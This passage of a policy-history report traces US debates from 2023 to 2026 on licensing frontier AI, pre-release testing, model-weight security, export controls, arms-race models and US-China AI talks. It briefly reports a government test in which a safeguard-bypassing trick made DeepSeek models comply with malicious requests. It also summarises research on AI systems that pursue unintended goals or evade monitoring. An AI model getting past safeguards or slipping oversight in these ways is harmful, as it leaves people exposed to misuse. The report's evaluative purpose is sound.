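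In June, Murdick called licensing "a common proposal we hear." If Congress chose it, he said, existing agencies would probably need new powers, and Congress might have to create another agency to fill the gaps between them. *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) lists questions to answer first, including how to pay for the system, how long it would take to set up and how to keep large companies from capturing the regulator. Murdick did want more testing. He said the United States was at the lax end of a range that ran from the software industry's habit of releasing products without thorough tests to the clinical trials required for drugs.

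A sharper difference emerged at the September hearing, where Alstott warned that AI could already help terrorists plan biological attacks. Minutes later, Murdick said that the information was already very easy to get, and that other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved a higher priority. He wanted to start by gathering evidence through voluntary and compulsory reports of harm caused by AI. He also wanted to train more auditors and catalogue the powers that agencies already had. He thought any new agency should start small, because one that received a billion dollars at once would waste some of it.

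Murdick did suggest a licence for users. People might have to learn when to believe a certain type of model before they could use it, just as drivers must qualify to use a car. This would help with a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much, but it would not stop a criminal with a stolen copy of a model, which was the danger Matheny had in mind.

The two also differed on hardware, though only in emphasis. Matheny wanted the government to fund research, which he called a "moonshot", on controls built into AI chips that would prevent anyone from developing large models without safeguards. When Senator Maggie Hassan raised a similar idea, Murdick replied that he knew of no clear way to build it.

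Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, and Matheny had led both. Yet they disagreed on licensing, the most controversial proposal of the year, which suggests that Open Philanthropy was not dictating policy to its grantees. CSET's Helen Toner preferred reporting to licensing when she and Tim Fist wrote up their workshops that autumn.

### Arguments over licensing

The best argument for a licence is that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Ordinary law punishes companies after they cause harm, which works when they can stop the harm and pay for it. A company may be unable to do either if strangers have copied a model that can help start a pandemic.

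Matheny also thought strict testing would be good for business. He argued that government safety standards had helped American aviation and drug companies win customers' trust, and that a serious accident could set AI back as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. The nuclear analogy has a weakness, because critics of nuclear regulation could say that the response to those accidents, rather than the accidents themselves, held the industry back. But it does show that an industry may suffer if it waits for a disaster before accepting rules.

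Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported government approval of certain AI systems before release, and an April 2023 poll in which 70 per cent did.

A practical objection to licensing is that the office needs a test that can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If companies submitted 200 models over ten years, ten of them dangerous, and the test caught 80 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly failed 10 per cent of the safe ones, the office would stop eight dangerous models, miss two and hold up 19 safe ones. Holding up that many safe models might be justified if each dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, but might not be if the worst outcome were a lot of convincing spam. In 2023 nobody knew how accurate the tests were or how many models were dangerous.

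At the June hearing, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she feared that neither Congress nor the agencies knew enough to design a licensing system for such fast-moving technology. She preferred registration, which would let the government watch developers and intervene against harm without first approving their work. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury added that broad licensing would stop students from experimenting, and suggested reserving it for products that affect many people.

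Other critics shared Deborah Raji's worry that licences would protect the companies already in the lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported licensing at a Senate hearing on 16 May, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) noted the next day. The advocacy group Americans for Prosperity replied in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* that this was easy for a company with billions of dollars behind it. It predicted that start-ups would deliberately stay below whatever size triggered the requirement.

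That objection is weaker against the GovAI proposal, which would have covered only models more dangerous than any then on sale and which suggested subsidies for smaller applicants. But it grows stronger over time, because better algorithms let smaller companies build models with the same abilities, and a licence requirement tied to dangerous abilities would then apply to those companies too.

The Stanford law professor Ho (2023) told a House committee in December that the government should not use licensing to restrict the development of general-purpose models. He rejected the argument that only a few well-equipped companies should build them. He favoured better reporting of real harms, followed by rules aimed at those harms. Like Murdick's similar advice, this approach works for harms that start small and repeat, but not for a catastrophe with no earlier cases.

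### Promises, reports and an institute

The White House chose a lighter approach while this debate continued. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised internal and external testing of new models before release, including for biological and cyber risks. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights and to limit access to employees who needed them for their work. Eight more companies joined in September.

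The commitments included no penalty for breaking them and applied only to models more powerful than those then available. At a Senate hearing the following week, Senator Richard Blumenthal thanked the companies but still listed licences for high-risk AI development among the rules he wanted, according to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*. He also wanted independent testing, preferably by a new government body. He and Senator Josh Hawley published a licensing plan in September, but Congress did not enact it.

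Biden could not do much more without Congress. The Defense Production Act let his administration demand companies' test results, but gave it no general power to forbid the release of a model. Requiring a licence to publish model weights might also have violated the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who had argued that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption code. The court later agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the case never settled the question. Model weights are less obviously speech than code, because no human can read them, but a company or a researcher would probably have sued to block a licensing rule.

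Licensing also lacked dependable support in Congress. Lofgren, a Democrat, had doubts about it, and some Republicans regarded even the reporting rules as a threat to liberty. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz wrote that the administration had seen AI regulation as an opportunity to spy on Americans and restrict speech. AI companies also disagreed about licences, which Altman supported and Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed.

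On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. Britain had announced its own institute a few days earlier. In June Matheny had asked Congress to give NIST enough money for its work on AI risks, but he had not proposed an institute. No published document traces the American institute to a proposal by RAND or GovAI.

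The institute could test models only if companies agreed. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. Officials could tell the companies what they found but could not delay a launch.

Licensing was dropped, in that no government office gained the power to refuse permission. Testing survived in a weaker form. Matheny and Alstott had wanted the government to ensure that testing happened, but the executive branch relied on invitations and required companies to report only the tests they had already done.

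### Testing under the second Trump administration

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He said "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies and continued to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also began to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems and to resist foreign regulation of American companies, two tasks that had little to do with the Oxford proposals.

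In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The evaluation resembled those that Anderljung and colleagues had proposed, but they wanted a regulator to decide whether a developer could safely release a model. The centre was instead warning customers about a competitor's model that was already on the internet and that no American official could withdraw.

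After Anthropic warned about its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House reconsidered testing before release. A reported draft order would have had the government "vet" frontier models, which is the closest the executive branch is known to have come to Alstott's proposal, but the version President Trump signed in June made cooperation voluntary. There is no public evidence that officials went back to the 2023 proposals.

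On 29 September 2026, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards their controls should meet.

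Several of the 2023 proposals included outside auditing. Anderljung and colleagues wanted external experts to examine models, Alstott wanted independent assessors, and Murdick wanted a stronger auditing profession. But many industries use auditing, and no source shows that the accord's version came from these proposals. The accord also differs from Alstott's plan in the part he cared about most, because an auditor who works for a company can report that a model is unsafe but cannot keep it off the market.

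### Open release, leaks and theft

Testing a model before release does little good if someone has already stolen it. Anderljung and colleagues called the wider difficulty of keeping dangerous models from spreading the "proliferation problem". Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it was much cheaper, so many more people could afford to misuse a dangerous model than to build one.

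Their examples show how differently a model's abilities can spread:

| Original model | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which makes realistic faces | Its developer, Nvidia, published it; fake social media accounts later used its pictures | Immediate |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Meta gave researchers access, and users posted the weights online against its terms | About a week |
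| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers imitated it for less than $600, using answers from a related OpenAI model | About 3 months |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | DeepMind independently built a better one | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes | Other researchers reproduced it and published the result | About 2 years |

Of these cases, better security could have prevented only the LLaMA leak. The Stanford copy was less worrying than its low price suggests, because later research found that such imitations fell short of the original. DeepMind and the AlphaFold researchers did not need to steal anything. Protecting weights therefore keeps an ability secret only for a time, perhaps a year or two judging by these examples.

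Anderljung and colleagues thought open release was generally valuable, because it lowers costs and lets academics examine what companies build, but they made an exception for models that might be dangerous. Cybersecurity researchers who find a flaw often keep it quiet until the affected company has fixed it, and developers might similarly wait to publish a model until they could show that this was safe. The comparison fails if no fix ever arrives. A software company can usually repair a flaw within months, but nobody can protect people against every pathogen that a model might help to design.

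Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, opposed such restrictions at the June hearing. He argued that open research had made the United States the leader in AI, and that secrecy had slowed the United States more than China. Representative Ted Lieu wondered how America could stay ahead if its rivals could copy everything. Matheny took a middle position. He wanted developers to test the largest models for dangerous uses before publishing them, since they could not take them back.

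Matheny was more worried about theft. At the April hearing, senators and witnesses discussed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Matheny thought an international pause would be almost impossible to verify. But he said the strongest argument for one was that American laboratories needed time to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. He recommended that the Defense Department write security requirements into its contracts with AI developers.

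### RAND's security levels

RAND turned this concern into a detailed plan in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, including Alstott. It identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a data centre. It then sorts attackers into five categories by the resources they can devote to one operation, and defines a security level for each. A system reaches a level if it would probably stop attackers in the matching category.

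| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary spying operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
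| 5 | The most capable states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budget for the highest category is a million times that of the lowest, so calling a model "secure" means little unless the company says which attackers it is secure against. A developer could stop every amateur and most criminals and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence service.

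Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring skilled testers to try to steal them. They concluded that no company could yet reach the fifth level and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies.

Companies can also defend against theft by limiting how fast data leaves their networks. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. A thief could copy it over a connection of one gigabit a second in about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes more than 18 days, and security staff have a much better chance of noticing it. The method works less well for small models, and it doesn't stop an employee who can walk out with a hard drive.

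The plan's influence is clearest in companies' own policies. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to RAND's levels by name when it sets out how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. When Anthropic tightened security in May 2025, it limited outgoing traffic from its systems, but it said those protections were not designed to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced states.

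### From the order to the export of weights

RAND's final report came out in May 2024, seven months after Biden's order, so it cannot have been a source for the order's rules on weights. RAND's earlier testimony could have been a source, since Matheny and Alstott had both asked for protection against theft, although the order only required developers to describe their protections. But the companies' July commitments had also covered weights, so the drafters did not need RAND to alert them to the subject.

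A separate provision of the order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public and study the risks and benefits of models whose weights anyone can download. Commerce's telecommunications agency reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions, though future evidence might, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

The national security memorandum that Biden signed on 24 October 2024 focused on theft by foreign states. It made rivals' operations against the American AI industry a top intelligence priority and directed agencies to help developers protect their work by warning them of threats. It also made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before release. Anderljung and colleagues had presented testing and security as parts of one system of safety standards.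 The memorandum made both part of national security policy, without any licensing authority.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Framework went further by requiring a licence to export the weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies did not need this licence to build or sell a model in the United States. Companies from close allies were largely exempt, and officials would normally refuse applications for other destinations.

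The rule did not apply to published weights. A company that wanted to store its private model in a data centre in India might have needed a licence, but it could have published the same model online for anyone, including the Chinese army, to download. The rule also exempted private models less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding abilities that were already publicly available.

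This is defensible if companies keep their most dangerous models private for commercial reasons, as most leading American developers did. But it leaves the decision to them, and open release was one of the main routes to misuse that had worried Anderljung and colleagues. The government narrowed their idea of keeping dangerous models from spreading. It sought to keep weights from foreign states and foreign destinations but did not restrict publication at home.

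The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, just before most of its requirements were due to apply, so the control on weights had almost no practical effect. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration encouraged American companies to release open models, partly so that the rest of the world would not come to depend on Chinese ones. It also told security agencies to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees.

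California's SB 53 now contains the most direct legal duty on model security. Since January 2026, it has required the large developers it covers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It does not specify which of RAND's five kinds of attacker they must be able to stop.

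## Arms races, accidents and cooperation with rivals

Developers have a reason to skimp on the testing and security that Matheny and Alstott wanted, because both take time that a competitor may use to get ahead. Oxford researchers had worried about this incentive since at least 2013 and thought it applied to countries as well as companies. This concern is harder to reconcile with a policy of staying ahead of China than any of their other ideas about AI.

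### How a race lowers safety

In *AI Governance*, the Oxford programme's research agenda, Dafoe (2018) defined a technology race as a competition with large gains from being ahead. He wrote that developers under this pressure would give up safety, transparency and even democracy for a better chance of winning. He thought safety might require little more than great caution before deploying powerful AI, but a race discourages such caution.

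Dafoe cited a mathematical model that the Future of Humanity Institute had published five years earlier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster.

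A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. The team does not mind who wins if enmity is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if it is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, the enmity and the maximum capability are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to about 51. Winning instead of losing is worth about 0.8 to the team, so it gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 from the extra chance. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team has a reason to make the cut, and so does the other team. They stop cutting at 0.5, where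 the gain and the loss are equal. Each team still wins half the time, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time instead of a fifth.

In general, when nobody knows any team's capability, the teams settle at a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the probability of a disaster when the maximum capability is 1.

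| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams or more enmity between them makes a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing how the teams compare, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

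When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team does not try to overtake.

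In the formula, two things make the leader safer: a bigger lead and less enmity. Armstrong and colleagues favoured reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The model is very simple, with one winner, no regulator, and precautions that always slow a team down. Dafoe asked whether close races are more dangerous in general, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the rivals are far apart. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that there was an AI arms race, but warned that belief in one might lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

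### Dafoe's two remedies

Dafoe raised both possibilities. If a race was likely and close races were more dangerous, he wrote, it would arguably be better for the leaders to keep their capabilities from spreading. The Oxford agenda therefore already contained the argument that a lead improves safety in 2018, a year before CSET opened.

He gave more space to avoiding or ending a race. He described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last. The first would only set safety standards, which he thought feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check whether countries complied, as nuclear inspectors do. The third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would have a monopoly on developing the dangerous technology.

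Dafoe thought an agreement would be harder to reach on AI than on many other subjects, because cheating would be difficult to detect and could bring large rewards. But he saw some hope because China and the West had a "relatively cooperative relationship" compared with rivals in other arms races. That hope depended on hostility staying low, and the 2022 chip controls made the relationship worse.

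### "Technology Roulette" and the funder's reasoning

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, gave a similar warning in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report written for security officials. He accepted that the armed forces had good reasons to seek technological superiority, but argued that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger military can deter attacks, but that does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to countries that may spend less on safety. Danzig therefore expected progress towards superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

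He recommended planning for accidents and designing systems that fail less badly. The United States would also have to work with its opponents on shared reporting systems, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, because a virus or an AI system that another country released by accident could harm Americans too.

Danzig was in contact with several people who later connected Oxford to Washington. Dafoe thanked him in his agenda and cited the report. Jeff Alstott, then at the intelligence research agency that Matheny ran, spoke at the report's launch in June 2018, according to CNAS. Danzig also discussed the report with Dafoe at a GovAI seminar, according to a University of Oxford event listing titled *Technology Roulette*. But Danzig based his argument on American experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computers, so the worry about racing did not reach Washington from Oxford alone.

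Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report, and in January 2019 it cited the report to explain its founding grant to CSET. It agreed with Danzig that policymakers often focused too much on superiority. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects", which arise from a whole system rather than any one part. Its examples were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks for fear of losing its weapons if it waits. The foundation wrote that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make such risks much worse.

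The foundation created CSET to give officials advisers who understood the technology and would worry about accidents. It evidently did not create CSET to win a race with China.

### What CSET published on accidents and stability

Some of CSET's first staff shared this concern. In November 2018, shortly before CSET opened, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding warned in *Foreign Affairs* about "the dangers of zero-sum thinking" between America and China. Imbrie and Kania cite the essay in an early CSET brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, and warn that militaries might rush to deploy unsafe or untested systems to gain an advantage.

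Imbrie and Kania proposed selective cooperation with China and Russia to correct misunderstandings and prevent accidental escalation. The main drawback they described is that helping a rival make its AI more reliable reduces the risk of accidents but may also let the rival deploy better weapons sooner. They did not resolve this trade-off. It is sharper for AI than for a simple safety device, such as a lock on a warhead, because the same research makes an AI system both safer and more useful.

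CSET's article *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, published in *Defense One* in January 2020, suggested that the United States begin by adding AI safety to its existing talks with China and Russia on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. The article's example of the danger, in an extract published by CNAS (2020), is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that wanders into another country's waters. Russia aimed to field such a drone by 2027.

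CSET published an introduction to AI safety concepts in March 2021. That month, in an interview published by CNAS (2021), Toner described the pressure on militaries to move at "machine speed". *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief on how AI systems fail, followed in July. Some systems meet conditions their designers did not expect, some pursue a goal that differs subtly from the intended one, and some fail in ways people cannot monitor or stop in time.

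In one of their invented cases, an American missile defence system mistakes a glare on the horizon for a missile attack and automatically fires interceptors. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who believe they are under attack order a retaliatory strike.

Arnold and Toner listed competitive pressure first among the things that make accidents more likely. Their example was the 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning but which Boeing developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. Arnold and Toner recommended that the government collect accident reports, spend more on safety research, improve standards and testing, and work with other countries. They added that the United States could even engage with China on preventing accidents.

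### How this work compared with the work on chips

CSET's *Must Read Research*, a guide last updated in December 2023, counts more than 200 reports and 190 translations since 2019 but does not break them down by subject. Its list of recommended work, only a rough guide to the overall balance, has seven items on chips and chipmaking equipment, four on China and four on AI harms and risks, including the introduction to safety concepts and the accidents brief. The list omits the brief by Imbrie and Kania. CSET also describes its chip research as some of its "most widely cited and impactful work".

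The government's 2022 chip rule closely matched several of CSET's recommendations, but Biden's 2023 order included neither the collection of accident reports that the accidents brief recommended nor Alstott's similar safe harbour. The brief did attract some press attention, including an interview with Toner for the magazine *National Defense*, which CSET's *Algorithmic Warfare* records.

Part of the explanation is that the chip recommendations were easier to carry out. The Commerce Department could restrict chip exports under laws it already used, whereas safety research needed money from Congress and accident reports needed companies to admit mistakes.

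CSET was still working on the subject in October 2023, when it published *Decoding Intentions*, by Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Toner, on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. In the model's terms, making intentions believable is a way to reduce enmity.

### The talks in Geneva and the nuclear understanding

RAND also mentioned cooperation with rivals in 2023, but only briefly. Alstott told senators that the United States had to cooperate with allies and "communicate responsibly with our competitors" to make AI safe around the world, but he didn't explain how in any of his six recommendations.

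Two months later, in November 2023, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the former CSET fellow, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

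Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently. The understanding was not a treaty and had no means of verification.

The talks are the clearest case of the idea of cooperating with rivals reaching the executive branch. Their form and purpose were close to what Danzig and CSET had recommended, and a former CSET fellow helped to lead them. However, the nuclear commitment also came from within the government. The Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons, so the new element in Lima was China's agreement.

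Danzig might have seen little value in the Lima promise, because he had argued in his CNAS report that keeping humans in the loop brought little benefit and would bring less as technology advanced. In Arnold and Toner's missile case, for example, the American system fires only interceptors and human commanders in China order the retaliation, so both countries could have kept the promise and still gone to war. Danzig had recommended shared reporting systems, and one for false alarms would have helped more than the promise.

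### Whether rivalry displaced safety

In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo makes the strongest case for displacement. He argues that safety rules cannot work worldwide unless the Chinese government and Chinese companies help to write them, and that American policy has made this nearly impossible. If each side also believes that the first to build extremely capable AI will gain a decisive advantage, a policy meant to reduce danger would create a new one, because the side that is behind would have a reason to attack the leader's data centres, or to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced chips.

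Triolo's best example is Dario Amodei, whom Dafoe singled out for thanks in the 2018 agenda. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between America and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". By 2025 he was head of Anthropic and, in Triolo's words, a "staunch proponent" of winning that race.

The Geneva talks count against the simplest version of this argument, because the Biden administration both imposed the chip controls and sought the talks, and Chhabra worked on technology policy throughout. A more accurate version is that the administration put far more effort into rivalry than into cooperation. The Chinese complaints in Geneva also suggest that the controls made cooperation harder.

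The argument fits 2025 better. In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China presented a network of its own AI safety organisations at the same summit, according to Triolo, who was there. In June the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from its AI institute's name. In July the White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race".

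The think tanks still work on both subjects. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, collects papers on how the race could make the world less stable. RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of advanced AI helped commission them. CSET is still working on the controls, and *Compete*, its page for research on competitiveness, lists a September 2026 report on tracking AI chips to stop smuggling.

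### Whether a lead buys time for safety

People who wanted to stay ahead of China could answer that they still cared about safety and that the chip controls were a safety policy. On this view, if two countries are level, neither can pause to fix a dangerous model without falling behind, but a country with a two-year lead can spend one of those years on testing and still be ahead. The leading country could also offer its rival a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Triolo quotes a version of this plan in which democracies isolate their worst adversaries until those countries are better off joining.

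The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the first step but shows how the policy could fail. Suppose the controls double the leader's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also double the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level stays at 0.5, because 0.2 ÷ 0.4 and 0.4 ÷ 0.8 are equal. The controls would have changed who was likely to win without making the winner more careful.

The leader's closest competitor may be another company in the same country. Suppose two American companies have capabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, a Chinese company has 0.70, and chip controls lower the Chinese company's capability to 0.50. The leader is still 0.05 ahead of the second company, so its safety level in the model does not change. Export controls can give a country time, but only a domestic rule or an agreement between its companies can stop them from using all of that time to compete with each other.

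For that reason, the argument is much stronger when a government combines export controls with safety rules at home. The Biden administration had begun to do so by requiring reports from developers and making voluntary agreements on testing. Its national security memorandum of October 2024 called for the United States to lead the development of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. But neither the official grounds for the 2022 chip rule nor Sullivan's speech is good evidence that officials restricted chips to gain time for safety work.

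The second Trump administration weakened both parts of that combination by ending the compulsory reports in January 2025 and approving the sale of powerful H200 chips to China that December. A government trying to gain time for safety would have had little reason to do either. The chip sales also fit poorly with the claim that rivalry displaced safety, because a government concerned only with beating China would not have made them. Commercial interests explain the sales better than either account does.

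The best evidence that a lead can give a developer more time is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public. Anthropic gave up sales that a competitor could have taken, and waiting would have been harder to justify if a rival had been about to release an equally capable model. But Anthropic made the decision voluntarily, and no federal law required it to wait.
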